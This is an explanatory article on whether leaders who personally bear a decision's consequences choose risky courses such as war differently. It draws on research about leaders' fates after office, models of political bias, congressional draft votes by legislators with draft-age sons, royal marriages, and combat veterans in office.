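# Does personal exposure to consequences change how leaders choose risky courses of action?

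## What counts as personal exposure, and how its effect is measured

Personal exposure is the degree to which a decision's consequences fall on the person who makes it. A king who leads a cavalry charge is more exposed than a prime minister who orders an invasion from a distant office, though voters may still end the prime minister's career if the war goes badly. A decision-maker is insulated when other people bear the harm. Political scientists, economists, psychologists and lawyers have all asked whether exposed people choose differently from insulated ones, usually under other names, such as accountability, deterrence, "skin in the game" or moral hazard (taking more risk because someone else bears some of the consequences). Much of the evidence comes from rulers and their wars, but the same question arises for bankers, surgeons and, more recently, companies that train or deploy AI models.

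Personal exposure takes several forms. Whether it makes people careful, as common sense suggests, depends a good deal on the form.

### Forms of exposure

The mildest form of personal exposure is sharing the harm that everyone else suffers, such as higher taxes, ruined trade or a child in the infantry. Leaders may also face physical danger, either in the fighting or from an enemy who tries to kill them in particular. They can lose office through regular removal, which follows established rules, as with an election defeat or a term limit, or through forcible removal, which involves force or the threat of it, as in a coup or a revolution. Punishment after office means exile, prison or death. Liability for damages means that a court makes the decision-maker pay the people harmed, a threat that company directors and doctors face much more often than heads of state do.

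Researchers long assumed that leaders simply try to stay in power and that losing it is the worst that can happen to them, so they did not separate loss of office from punishment afterward. In *Introducing Archigos*, the political scientists Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza argue that this assumption fits some rulers but badly misdescribes others. Wim Kok resigned as Dutch prime minister over his country's responsibility in the Srebrenica massacre and went on to well-paid seats on company boards. Saddam Hussein could not expect a similar life after leaving office. A theory that counts only years in power would treat their situations as alike because both men faced losing office.

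### When a penalty restrains and when it does the opposite

A penalty can influence a choice only if the choice changes the leader's chance of suffering it. For example, suppose a leader can either stop now or gamble on a risky war that has a 30% chance of success. For the leader personally, success has a value of 10, failure −10, and stopping −2. The expected value of gambling is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, which is worse than −2, so the leader stops.

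Now add a prison term that costs the leader 20. What happens next depends on when it applies:

| Prison follows | Value of gambling | Value of stopping | The leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | −4 | −2 | stops |
| failure only | −18 | −2 | stops |
| every outcome, success included | −24 | −22 | stops |
| failure or stopping, but not success | −18 | −22 | gambles |

A prison term that comes whatever the leader does lowers the value of continuing and the value of stopping equally, so it doesn't change the choice. One that follows only failure makes the leader more cautious. But if stopping also leads to prison, only victory keeps the leader out, and the leader takes a bet that looked bad before. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, which means taking a long shot because failure would be little worse than stopping now. It is most likely under truncated punishment, where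 the penalty has reached its limit and a worse outcome adds little or nothing to it, as when a ruler expects to be executed for even a small defeat.

The severity of a consequence therefore needs to be separated from how much it depends on the outcome. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, by Debs and Goemans, proposes a formal model that separates how much the result of an international dispute affects the leader's hold on office from how punishing it is to lose office. The lower each of these is, the more the leader will concede to reach a peaceful bargain. In this model, insulated leaders therefore find it easier to make peace, contrary to the common-sense expectation.

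Gains matter as well as losses. In the example above, if plunder, glory or a longer reign raised the personal value of success from 10 to 25 and the losses stayed the same, gambling would be worth 0.5 without any prison term, and the leader would go to war. So a leader who shares fully in the losses may still be reckless if their share in the gains is large enough.

Leaders also act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the actual danger. A ruler who wrongly trusts the palace guard will behave like one who is insulated from the consequences. A ruler who wrongly suspects a coup may start a war to prevent it. Historians can usually find out what happened to a ruler, but it is much harder to establish what the ruler expected when deciding.

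A leader's exposure can also change while the risky course is under way. Before a war, a leader may face no punishment for staying out, but once the war has begun, ending it without victory may bring punishment. According to *Peace at What Price?*, a book on how leaders end wars, punishment at home for failing to win is more likely for culpable leaders, meaning those whom people can credibly link to the decision to enter the war. The same threat could therefore discourage a leader from starting a war and later from stopping it, so evidence about one decision cannot substitute for evidence about the other.

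### Fisher's proposal

A thought experiment about nuclear weapons is a useful test of the definition. An officer follows the American president everywhere with a case that contains the codes for firing them. In March 1981 Roger Fisher, an expert on negotiation, suggested in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the code instead be implanted in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would carry a butcher knife, and the president would have to kill the volunteer by hand before launching. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *The Heart of Deterrence*, reprints the passage and the reaction Fisher reported from friends in the Pentagon. They were horrified and said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment, and that the president "might never push the button".

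Having to kill the volunteer is personal exposure only in a loose sense. The president would bear an emotional burden, but it would come from the launch procedure and would not depend on how the war turned out. It would be the same for a strike on a remote missile base as for one that killed a hundred million people. The president would also be exactly as safe from the war as before, with the same bunker to retreat to.

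The proposal does change how vivid the harm is. Slovic and Lin (2020), in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, connect this to psychic numbing, the tendency of feeling to fade as the number of victims grows. If every life counts equally, the value people place on saving lives should rise in proportion to the number at risk. But the first life produces the largest response, each further one adds less, and hardly anyone feels a difference between 87 deaths and 88. Sometimes the total response even shrinks as the number grows. Slovic and Lin cite the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg on American war planning, where the expected death toll rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. By Ellsberg's account, the planners had kept roughly the same list of targets, though it kept growing, and assumed hydrogen bombs in place of atomic ones. Nobody had made a new judgment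 that so much killing was necessary.

If Slovic and Lin are right, the president's judgment is already distorted, and having to kill the volunteer might correct it. The Pentagon's objection still has some force, because nuclear deterrence depends on the enemy believing that the president will retaliate, and the president would have to kill the volunteer before retaliating as well as before striking first.

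In a mid-1980s letter that Wellerstein also quotes, the physicist Owen Chamberlain described a scheme in which the 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower would each send a family member to live in the other. Chamberlain admitted that it was a gimmick, but it would expose leaders through their kin. A general who recommended a strike may be killing a grandchild, so the people who chose the war would bear part of its harm. Both this scheme and Fisher's would probably make leaders hesitate, but for different reasons, and a president's hesitation over Fisher's volunteer would not be evidence of how presidents behave when they or their families are in danger.

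### Archigos, a record of what happens to leaders

To study real rulers, researchers need to know who ruled, how each one lost power and what happened to them afterward. Their standard source is the Archigos dataset. The version that Goemans and colleagues introduced covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and contains 3,025 entries. A later version listed on the *Archigos* project page extends to the end of 2015, and the notes on individual cases have grown to almost 900 pages.

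The coders name one effective ruler per country at a time, regardless of who holds the formal title. Rafael Trujillo, for example, gave up the presidency of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942 but kept running the country, so they treat him as its ruler throughout. They then classify how each leader came to power and left it. Of the 3,025 entries, 1,955 end in a regular exit and 577 in an irregular one, usually forcible removal by domestic opponents. Another state deposed 72 leaders. Most of the rest died naturally, retired because of ill health or were still in power when the data ended.

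The coders also record whether the leader went unpunished, was exiled, was imprisoned or died violently within a year of leaving office. House arrest counts as imprisonment, and refuge in a foreign embassy counts as exile. If a leader suffered more than one of these fates, the coders record only the most severe. About three quarters of the leaders whose fate is known went unpunished, but the share is far lower among those forced out by domestic opponents.

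The one-year limit exists because a punishment soon after a leader's fall is probably related to conduct in office, while one ten years later may not be. But the limit also excludes late punishments that are related to it. Augusto Pinochet of Chile is recorded as unpunished, although British police arrested him in London in 1998, more than eight years after he left the presidency. Archigos is also of little help with the other forms of exposure, since it wasn't designed to measure a leader's share in the costs of a war or a narrow escape from assassination. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer dataset that goes back to 1789 and includes leaders' exits, but it has no separate entry for what happened to them afterwards, so research on exile and prison still requires Archigos or something like it.

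### Why the effect is hard to measure

The clearest way to measure the effect of exposure would be to assign it at random. Psychologists can do something similar with the public. In the survey experiments in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), 2,957 American adults read about an imaginary ground war with Iran and chose between continuing it and launching a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Most versions of the scenario said how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and the strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Because participants were randomly assigned to versions, the researchers could attribute differences between the groups' answers to these numbers. Even people opposed to nuclear weapons were more accepting of their use when projected troop deaths were higher. Support was also higher for a strike that cut those deaths from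 8,000 to zero than for one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although each would save 8,000 soldiers.

This is good evidence about how people respond to numbers of deaths, but not about personal exposure, because the participants were not leaders and none of them stood to lose anything. Researchers cannot randomly assign leaders to face personal danger, so they have to rely on the dangers leaders have actually faced, which have been very unevenly distributed.

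Rulers who fear a coup tend to govern different countries from rulers who don't. Their countries may be poorer or have worse neighbours, and either could lead to war whatever the ruler felt. Danger to a ruler can also be a result of war as well as a cause, and in Idi Amin's Uganda it was both. In 1978 part of Amin's army rebelled, the survivors fled into Tanzania, and he sent troops after them. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, reports that contemporaries saw the invasion mainly as a way of dealing with the threat from his own soldiers. The war then brought the Tanzanian army to Kampala and drove Amin into exile. A researcher who only counted wars and punished leaders couldn't tell from this case which had caused the other.

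Another difficulty is that dangerous jobs may attract people who don't mind danger. Between 1908 and 1915 Haiti lost eight successive presidents to exile, prison or violent death, yet there was always another candidate. Goemans and colleagues suggest that seeking the office may have been rational, since an ambitious politician out of power also risked persecution, and the presidency offered a chance to get rich. Temperament could also play a part. They find that leaders who came to power irregularly are over three times more likely to lose it irregularly, and someone who has staged a coup is willing to take risks. If such people start more wars, their exposure will look like the cause even if it had no effect.

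The wars are not a random sample either. Goemans points out that a leader who expects a peaceful retirement has little to gain from a war and much to lose, and so may fight only when victory looks likely. A leader who expects a coup anyway has less reason to be selective. Comparing the outcomes of their wars would then mix the effect of exposure with the effect of choosing different wars.

The usual remedy is a regression with controls, a statistical method that compares leaders who are similar in everything the researcher has measured. A threatened president, for example, is compared with safer leaders of countries that are about as rich, populous and democratic. Goemans used this method to study the danger itself, asking what makes leaders more likely to lose office. The analysis covered 10,938 yearly records on 2,130 leaders from 1919 to 2003 and estimated the risks of regular and forcible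 removal separately. When all exits were combined, a country's income per head seemed to have no bearing on whether its leader lost office, but forcible removal on its own was clearly less likely in richer countries.

A regression can show that exposure and risk-taking are correlated among leaders who are similar in other recorded respects. It cannot adjust for unrecorded factors, such as a ruler's nerve or a private warning about a plot, and more data of the same kind won't fix that. A regression by itself also doesn't establish whether the exposure or the risk-taking came first.

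A natural experiment is closer to a lottery, because an accident outside the decision-maker's control determines who is exposed. Suppose a country drafts only men. A legislator with a son of military age then has a personal stake in a war that a colleague with a daughter of the same age does not, and neither chose their child's sex. If the two groups vote differently on war, temperament and national wealth are poor explanations, because they should be much the same in both. But the difference measures the effect of exposure only if the child's sex affects votes in no other way. Raising a son might change a parent's politics for other reasons, so a researcher would check whether the difference disappears once the son is too old to serve.

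Even a sound natural experiment measures only the effect of one form of exposure on one group of people. A result about legislators with draft-age sons would not show how a dictator responds to the prospect of hanging. That response is hard to study in the same way, because chance rarely determines which dictators face that prospect.

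## Sharing in the costs: does it make leaders less willing to fight?

The idea that rulers would start fewer wars if they shared in the ordinary losses is old. In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795, translated by Ian Johnston in 2012), the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that if subjects have to consent to a war, they will hesitate, because they would have to fight the battles, pay for the war out of their own goods, repair the damage and carry a debt that never ends. In Kant's view, a ruler who owns the state gives up nothing, not even his hunting, fine dinners or pleasure palaces, so he can go to war for petty reasons, as if on "a sort of pleasant outing".

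Kant's argument has two premises. Leaders decide whether to fight by weighing what they personally stand to gain and lose, and they escape most of the harm a war does. If both are true, leaders will choose some wars that their countries would be better off without, which is a case of moral hazard. The first premise could be false because rulers might care about their subjects' suffering, and the second because they might lose the throne if they lose the war.

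Kant's remedy was what he called a republican constitution, with representative government and separate bodies to make the laws and carry them out. He distinguished this from democracy, which he thought was necessarily despotic. His argument relies on the requirement that the people who would bear the burdens of a war agree to it.

European history before Kant's time fits this view poorly. Blank, Dincecco and Zhukov (2017) compared European regimes between 1200 and 1800 and found that early parliamentary regimes fought significantly more wars than absolutist ones. One possible reason is that members of those parliaments were insulated too, since they rarely marched or went hungry themselves. Another is borrowing, which can let an assembly leave much of the bill to later taxpayers. Kant wanted to forbid states to borrow for foreign affairs, and he complained that a commercial people, whom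 his translator identifies as the English, had invented a form of credit that made war easy. Neither explanation is proven, but either would be consistent with Kant's reasoning, because the people who bear the harm of a war have not necessarily consented to it when an assembly does.

### The leader's share of gains and losses

The economists Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War* (2007), turned the argument into a formal model. Two countries face a possible war. War destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth whoever wins, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. Suppose the leader's country has wealth w and wins with probability p, and the rival has wealth v. The leader controls a share a of the country's wealth and would receive a share a′ of the spoils. Leaving bargaining aside, the leader wants war when

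a′ × p × G × v > a × [C + (1 − p) × G] × w

The left side is the leader's expected spoils. The right side is the leader's share of the expected losses, which are the destruction plus whatever the enemy would seize if it won. If we divide both sides by a, the leader's shares appear only as the ratio a′/a, which Jackson and Morelli call political bias. A leader with a bias of 1 faces the same balance of gain and loss as the country as a whole. So a king who owns half the country and would take half the spoils is no more willing to go to war than a citizen with a millionth of each.

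A simpler version treats all the losses as one sum. A leader who takes share b of the gains and share c of the losses fights when b × p × G is greater than c × C, where G and C are now the total gains and losses. If p = 0.5, G = 100 and C = 80, the country can expect to gain 50 and lose 80, so the war is bad for the country.

| Share of gains (b) | Share of costs (c) | Leader's expected gain | Leader's cost | The leader |
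|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.8 | stays at peace |
| 2% | 1% | 1.0 | 0.8 | fights |
| 2% | 2% | 1.0 | 1.6 | stays at peace |

The leader in the second row bears the same share of the costs as the leader in the first, but fights because of a larger share of the gains. Kant's ruler is an extreme case, who stands to gain from war and bears none of its costs. A ruler who bore no costs but also had nothing to gain would have no reason to go to war, so insulation from the costs does not by itself make a leader warlike.

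Leaders can also be too exposed to the costs of war. If the spoils were worth 200, the country could expect to gain 100 at a cost of 80, so the war would be worth fighting, at least in these crude terms. A leader with 1% of the gains and 2% of the costs would still refuse it. Jackson and Morelli allow for this possibility. For example, a democratic leader who expects to lose office after a defeat may give too much weight to the costs of war and have a bias below 1.

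Leaders who want a war don't always start one, because countries can bargain. If both leaders are unbiased, at most one will want to fight, and the other can always offer a payment or territory that both prefer to war, provided the agreement is binding. Such a deal exists because fighting destroys wealth that the two sides could otherwise divide. Jackson and Morelli suggest this could help explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if their leaders tend to be less biased than dictators.

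In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War would destroy a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner would take 40% of the loser's. An unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid this war, because the fighting would destroy 10 and the expected gains and losses from conquest cancel out. Without a payment, a rival leader attacks if their bias is above 1.5. A moderately insulated rival, with a bias between 1.5 and 3, will settle for a payment of 10 or less, so the result is extortion rather than war. A more strongly insulated rival demands more than the first country will pay, so war follows.

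Citizens may therefore want an insulated leader. If their country collects the payment, they benefit from a leader who seems too eager to fight. But they have to choose the leader before they know the circumstances. If it turned out that the winner could take 60% of the loser's wealth, a leader with a bias of 3 would demand about 17, the other side would still pay no more than 10, and the citizens would get a war they didn't want.

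Removing the bias also does not guarantee peace when agreements are not binding. In Jackson and Morelli's example, both leaders share fully in their countries' losses, and a country with wealth of 1 faces one with wealth of 10, again with even odds. The larger country would pay up to 1.9 for peace, but the smaller one would still gain by attacking after taking the money, so they fight.

In Jackson and Morelli's account, leaders hold back from war because they fear losing office if they are defeated. In the Debs and Goemans model, leaders can also lose office over a humiliating settlement, so the same fear makes concessions harder. Which account fits a ruler depends on whether backing down is as dangerous for them as losing a war.

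Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, found that war did not systematically shorten leaders' time in office. This partly supports the premise that leaders who order wars escape the consequences. But leaders choose many of their wars and presumably avoid some that would remove them from power, and an average can hide large differences between winners and losers. Time in office also doesn't capture the exile, imprisonment and death that Archigos records.

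### Sons, daughters and the draft

The earlier comparison between legislators' sons and daughters comes from McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023). *No Kin in the Game* examines votes on conscription in the US Congress between 1917 and 1974, a period that includes both world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

They found 248 such votes and could establish for 140 of them which side favoured the draft. This often required reading old newspapers. In 1917, for example, isolationists backed a proposal to let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days, because the original bill provided for a draft without any call for volunteers. Census records, obituaries and other sources supplied the details of legislators' families. The data cover 26,373 individual votes by 2,287 legislators, who had 5,737 children. Of these votes, 58% favoured conscription.

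The main comparison uses 9,920 of these legislator-votes, cast by 1,427 legislators who had at least one child of draft age. McGuirk and colleagues included children up to four years below the minimum draft age, since a boy of 15 might well become old enough before the war ended. Legislators with a draft-age son voted for conscription 56% of the time, compared with 63% for those with a draft-age daughter but no draft-age son. The gap was between 7 and 11 percentage points when the researchers held the number of sons and of children constant, depending on what else they controlled for.

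The true effect of exposure is probably somewhat larger, because legislators with daughters were partly exposed too. A draft-age daughter might have a husband who could be called up. Among legislators with daughters and no sons, support for the draft was about 61% when a daughter was of draft age and 67% when none was.

Among legislators with one son, support for conscription was 18.8 points higher when the son was just above the draft's upper age limit than when he was just below it. Support did not change at that age among legislators with one daughter. This suggests that legislators were responding to whether their sons could be drafted, not just to having a son.

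The researchers also followed legislators over time. A legislator was 12.7 points more likely to support conscription one year after a son became too old for it than one year before, relative to colleagues whose daughters passed the same age. The estimate for that single year is imprecise, but the one for three years afterwards is similar and more precise. McGuirk and colleagues conclude that private interest was at work. If legislators had opposed conscription because a son's danger taught them what it does to families in general, they would still have known this after he passed the age limit. Fear for a child is hardly selfishness in the ordinary sense, but most of the legislator's colleagues and many of the voters did not share that stake.

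The effect is large relative to the danger. Across the four wars, about 1.2% of Americans who served died in battle, or roughly 0.2% of the men registered for the draft. Some well-connected families could also keep their sons out of combat, though this had its own drawbacks. Yet having a draft-age son changed legislators' votes about as much as having a president from their own party, which raised support for conscription by 11 points.

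McGuirk and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if every member of Congress had had a draft-age son. They looked for votes on which the majority favoured conscription but most legislators with draft-age sons did not, and found 30 out of 88. The calculation assumes that Congress would have voted on identical bills, which would have been unlikely if its members' interests had been different. The result also depends on the method. Of the 88 votes, 17 had margins smaller than the lowest estimate of the effect, 6 points, and 43 had margins smaller than the highest, 18.8 points.

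In April 1917 Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed exposing members of Congress more directly, by making them subject to the draft. Frank Clark of Florida supported the amendment, saying it would be cowardly to declare war and send boys to fight "while our precious hides are exempt". The House rejected it by 130 votes to 86.

### From draft votes to decisions on war

This is unusually good evidence that a personal stake can change a political decision. It is weaker evidence that exposed leaders would start fewer wars, because the conscription votes were about who would fight and how many, and most concerned wars already under way. A legislator could, for example, support the war in Vietnam and still want volunteers to fight it.

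The 30 votes that might have gone the other way illustrate the problem. One was on a 1971 proposal to withdraw from southeast Asia, which would have ended American involvement two years before the Paris peace agreement did. Another was on the Hatfield-Goldwater amendment of 1970, which would have raised military pay to attract enough volunteers to make the draft unnecessary. If it had passed, legislators' sons would have been safer, but the war could have continued with volunteers.

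McGuirk and colleagues also tested whether exposure had a wider effect. They identified well-known hawks and doves in each Congress and checked how often other legislators sided with the hawks. Legislators with draft-age sons did so less often on votes connected with the draft, but were no different on all other votes. This result is reassuring about the method, because a general difference in outlook between parents of sons and parents of daughters should have appeared in other votes too. However, it does not support the idea that having a son at risk made legislators less hawkish in general. It is also not a direct test of attitudes to war, since the comparison includes votes on any subject that divided the hawks from the doves.

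Legislators also differ from the presidents and rulers who command armies. One member of Congress rarely decides the outcome of a vote, so voting may be partly a gesture to constituents or family. A president's decision can send a particular person's child into battle, which might make a president with a son in the army more cautious than the legislators were. The pressures of office might instead outweigh any private concern. These data don't show which is more likely.

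When conscription is popular, a legislator who opposes it to protect a son is going against the voters, contrary to Kant's assumption that an exposed leader will choose more as the people would. McGuirk and colleagues found signs of this in the First World War. Senators facing re-election were more likely than their colleagues to support conscription, which suggests that it was popular, and legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. By the Cold War, senators facing re-election were less likely to support the draft, and having a draft-age son no longer hurt a legislator's chances of re-election.

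The same private stake separated legislators from voters in 1917 and may have brought them closer by 1970. McGuirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which group represented the public better on average. Legislators with daughters may have ignored the costs of the draft, or those with sons may have given too little weight to its benefits. In the simple model above, a parent whose son is in danger might bear a larger share of the costs than of the gains, and would then refuse some wars worth fighting. The study establishes that private costs influence decisions, but not whether the insulated legislators chose too much conscription. That depends on how much the country needed, which was very different in 1917 or 1941 than in 1970.

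### Citizens facing the draft

Kant's claim was about citizens, who he thought would be reluctant to vote for a war they had to fight. Research on the American public supports him. The Vietnam War draft lottery ranked young men for call-up by randomly drawn birthdays, which created a natural experiment. McGuirk and colleagues report that in two studies of the lottery, Bergan (2009) and Erikson and Stoker (2011), those more exposed to conscription became sharply less supportive of the war. Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) found in an experiment that the prospect of a draft reduced Americans' support for war.

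Unlike the votes in Congress, these studies measure support for war itself. The lottery studies also involve real exposure, since a man with an unlucky number could be sent to Vietnam. But he had no power over the war and nothing obvious to gain from it, whereas a head of government may have a victory to win and a reputation to protect.

Together with the evidence from Congress, this gives fairly strong support to the premise that people weigh what they personally stand to lose. It also suggests a drawback of relying on volunteers to fight. If fewer families expect to send anyone to a war, more voters are in the position of Kant's ruler, and requiring their consent will restrain leaders less.

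### Royal families

Owen Chamberlain's proposed exchange of leaders' relatives has a rough precedent in the royal marriages of early modern Europe. For most of European history, monarchs decided on war, and many had relatives on the other side. A king whose daughter was queen of a neighbouring country had a personal reason not to invade it.

In *A Network of Thrones*, Benzell and Cooke (2021) studied the Christian monarchies of Europe from 1495 to 1918, using royal family trees and records of wars. Simply comparing related and unrelated rulers is misleading because families often arranged marriages to end or prevent a conflict, so the pairs of rulers most likely to fight were also more likely to become relatives. In their 2018 working paper, Benzell and Cooke report that such comparisons show no consistent relationship between war and family ties through living relatives.

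They solved this by studying deaths that weakened the ties between rulers, such as when a princess who linked two royal houses died of illness or in childbirth. These deaths usually had nothing to do with politics, and Benzell and Cooke excluded assassinations and others with a plausible political cause. After the remaining deaths, wars between the two rulers became more frequent and lasted longer, and the effect persisted for about a decade. The death of a close relative who did not link the two families had no such effect, so grief or disorder at court is an unlikely explanation.

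Two rulers whose children had married became 9.5 percentage points more likely to be at war in a given year if they lost all family connection, according to the American Economic Association's summary of *Family ties* (2021). The share of monarchs with family ties tripled over the period studied, and war became about half as common after 1800. Benzell and Cooke attribute nearly half of that decline to kinship.

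This evidence has an advantage over the votes in Congress because monarchs usually had a large say in war and peace. Its weakness is that a royal marriage did much more than put a relative in danger. Catherine, a Habsburg married to the king of Poland, reported to her father on her husband's dealings with Muscovy. Other princesses served as representatives, and a marriage could encourage trade between the two countries. Benzell and Cooke mainly see family ties as channels of information that made bargaining easier. If they are right, the marriages left monarchs better informed about each other but no more exposed to the costs of war. According to the association's summary, too, concern for relatives may not have been the main reason for peace.

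Kinship could also spread a war. When rebellious nobles in Bohemia offered their throne to Frederick V of the Palatinate in 1619, he was a fairly weak prince, but his father-in-law was king of England and his uncle by marriage was king of Denmark. Both countries were eventually drawn into what became the Thirty Years' War, and the Spanish Habsburgs came to the aid of their Austrian cousins. Benzell and Cooke found some evidence of more war among rulers who shared an ancestor, as opposed to a living link through marriage, and they connect this with disputes over who should inherit a throne.

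Kant had no faith in royal marriages either. He thought they had endangered Europe by letting rulers acquire whole countries as if they were property. A marriage gave a ruler a relative to lose in a war, but it could also give the ruler's family a reason to fight, because it could give them a claim to the other throne.

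## Physical danger: rulers in battle, combat veterans and targeted leaders

A king who went to war could endanger a daughter living at a foreign court, and he risked his own life if he led the army. Physical danger seems the most direct form of personal exposure. People often say that leaders would start fewer wars if they had to fight, or if they had once fought, but these are separate claims. A king who will lead his army faces danger in the war he is considering. A president who fought as a young lieutenant may be influenced by the memory, but the new war is no more dangerous for that president than for one who never served. An enemy may also try to kill a leader who stays far from the front, and that threat can reach a president as easily as a king.

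### Rulers who led their own armies

The danger of dying in battle did not stop every ruler from going to war. In 1578 Sebastian of Portugal, who was 24 and had no children, led an invasion of Morocco and died there, and two years later the king of Spain took over Portugal. Gustavus Adolphus brought Sweden into the Thirty Years' War and died at the battle of Lützen in 1632. Charles XII of Sweden spent most of his reign at war until he was shot dead at a siege in Norway in 1718. But famous cases are a poor guide to how danger affected rulers, because they leave out kings who stayed at peace for fear of being killed.

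No study appears to have tested whether rulers who commanded in person began fewer wars than those who stayed at home. Such a study would be hard to do well because kings often chose whether to command, and those who did may have been the ones who liked war. Commanding also brought rewards, such as glory and the loyalty of the army. In the terms of Jackson and Morelli's model, it could raise a ruler's share of the gains as well as the costs, so it could make him either more or less willing to start a war.

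Kings were also safer in battle than their soldiers in one respect, because captors had much to gain by keeping a king alive. Charles V's army captured Francis I of France at Pavia in 1525, and Charles released him the next year after Francis signed a treaty and handed over two of his sons as hostages. Francis repudiated the treaty, joined an alliance against Charles within months and went back to war, knowing that Charles held his sons. Charles kept the boys until 1530. One king's behaviour proves little, but it counts against the idea behind Owen Chamberlain's exchange of relatives.

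### Queens, kings and who did the fighting

Comparing queens with kings offers an indirect test. European queens seldom led troops into battle, whereas many kings did, at least in the earlier centuries. If the danger of battle restrains rulers, queens should have gone to war more often than kings.

*Queens* (Dube and Harish, 2020) finds that European states between 1480 and 1913 took part in more wars under queens than under kings. A simple comparison of the two could mislead, because a country might have accepted a queen only in unusual circumstances that could also have affected its wars. Dube and Harish therefore used a method called instrumental variables, comparing only the differences in female rule predicted by accidents of birth among the previous monarchs. A queen was less likely to follow if those monarchs' first child was a boy, and more likely if one of them had a sister.

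The method works only if the births affect war solely through the sex of the next ruler. This is plausible for a first-born son but less certain for a sister, because a monarch's sister could marry into a foreign dynasty and create the kind of family tie that Benzell and Cooke associate with peace.

Even if the method is sound, it identifies the effect of having a queen, and queens differed from kings in more than their freedom from the battlefield. The pattern of attacks suggests that this freedom was not the main difference. Single queens were more likely than single kings to be attacked, perhaps because neighbours thought them weak, but a queen who is invaded has not chosen a risky course. Married queens were more likely than married kings to attack. If safety from battle made queens aggressive, it should have done so whether or not they were married.

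Dube and Harish explain the difference by how royal couples divided the work. Queens were more inclined than kings to enlist their spouses to help them rule, and the extra help allowed married queens to pursue more aggressive policies. During the conquest of Granada, for example, Ferdinand of Aragon led the army while his wife, Isabella of Castile, raised money and organised supplies. She was safer than a king in the field, but her husband was there, so it is unclear whether a married queen was less exposed than a king who sent a general.

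The result rules out the simple claim that female rulers brought peace. It is consistent with the idea that rulers shielded from battle fight more, but also with danger in battle having no effect on anyone.

### What combat veterans do in office

The evidence on leaders who faced danger in the past is much better. Researchers have long disagreed about how military service affects a person's view of war. One school holds that it makes force seem a normal and effective answer to political problems. Another, which goes back to the political scientist Samuel Huntington and the sociologist Morris Janowitz, regards professional officers as more cautious than civilians because they know the harm war does and their own people will die in it.

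In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, the political scientists Horowitz and Stam (2012) suggested that both schools could be right about different soldiers. Those who only trained and lived in barracks might grow used to the idea of force, while those who fought might learn how much harm it does. To test this, they added the life histories of more than 2,500 heads of state to the Archigos data for 1875 to 2004. They counted leaders as combat veterans if they had been deployed to a zone where the enemy might kill them, and recorded separately whether leaders had belonged to a rebel group. They then looked at which leaders started militarized disputes, using records that ended in 2001. These disputes are incidents in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

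The table gives the results from this 2012 draft. The first column of figures is the share of yearly records in which a leader started a dispute. The second is the estimated yearly probability of starting one, adjusted for factors such as the country's power, its form of government, the leader's age and whether anyone had recently challenged the country.

| Leader's background | Raw share | Adjusted probability |
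|---|---|---|
| No military service | 14% | 12% |
| Service with combat | 22% | 13% |
| Service without combat | 24% | 18% |
| Rebel group | 22% | 17% |

The version published under the same title in 2014 also concluded that former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were the most likely to start disputes and wars. Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush both served without seeing combat. In the table, leaders who never served started the fewest disputes on average, which does not support the popular belief that these "chicken hawks" are the most dangerous.

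After the adjustments, combat veterans were about as likely to start a dispute as leaders who had never served, so the study doesn't show that combat makes leaders peaceful either. If combat does make leaders more cautious, it seems only to offset the effect of the rest of military service. Nikita Khrushchev is an example of how limited that caution can be. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he wrote to President Kennedy that he had taken part in two wars and knew that war ends only when it "has rolled through cities and villages". He seems to have meant it, but he had also sent the missiles to Cuba.

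### Does combat teach caution?

The most informative comparison is between veterans who saw combat and those who didn't, because both groups had joined the armed forces. Horowitz and Stam argue that soldiers have rarely been able to choose whether they see combat, and that only a few Western armies have let them pick a safe speciality, and only recently. If so, who saw combat was largely a matter of chance. But it also depended on when and where a person served. Someone who served only in peacetime could not have seen combat, and a country that has just been through a major war may differ from one that hasn't in ways that influence its next leaders, whether or not they fought.

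Countries might also pick veterans when they expect trouble, so Horowitz and Stam looked at leaders who took over by the normal rules after a predecessor died of natural causes, since nobody chooses when that happens. Separately, they looked at countries that had gone five years without a dispute. Leaders who had served but not seen combat were still more likely to start disputes than leaders who had never served, which supports half of the argument.

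The evidence is weaker for the other half of the claim, that combat experience restrains leaders. In the countries without recent disputes, the odds of starting one were about 2.1 times as high under leaders with non-combat service as under leaders who had never served, and about 1.9 times as high under combat veterans, so the two kinds of veteran hardly differed. Among leaders who took office after their predecessor died naturally, the figures were 2.9 and 1.9, but this group had only about a hundred leaders, so the gap could easily be chance. Horowitz and Stam suggest that in a country with little history of disputes, switching to any leader with a military background makes some dispute more likely. That may be right, but then the restraining effect of combat disappears in the very countries where it is less likely to be confused with something else.

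The type of government also matters a good deal. In the harshest autocracies, leaders who had served in the military but not in combat were about 15 percentage points more likely to start a dispute in a given year than those who had never served, and combat veterans were about 8 points more likely. Elsewhere, both differences were around one point and could have been due to chance. These figures exclude former rebels. Horowitz and Stam illustrate their findings by contrasting Bush with a decorated veteran such as Kennedy, but this version of the analysis detects no effect in countries like the United States.

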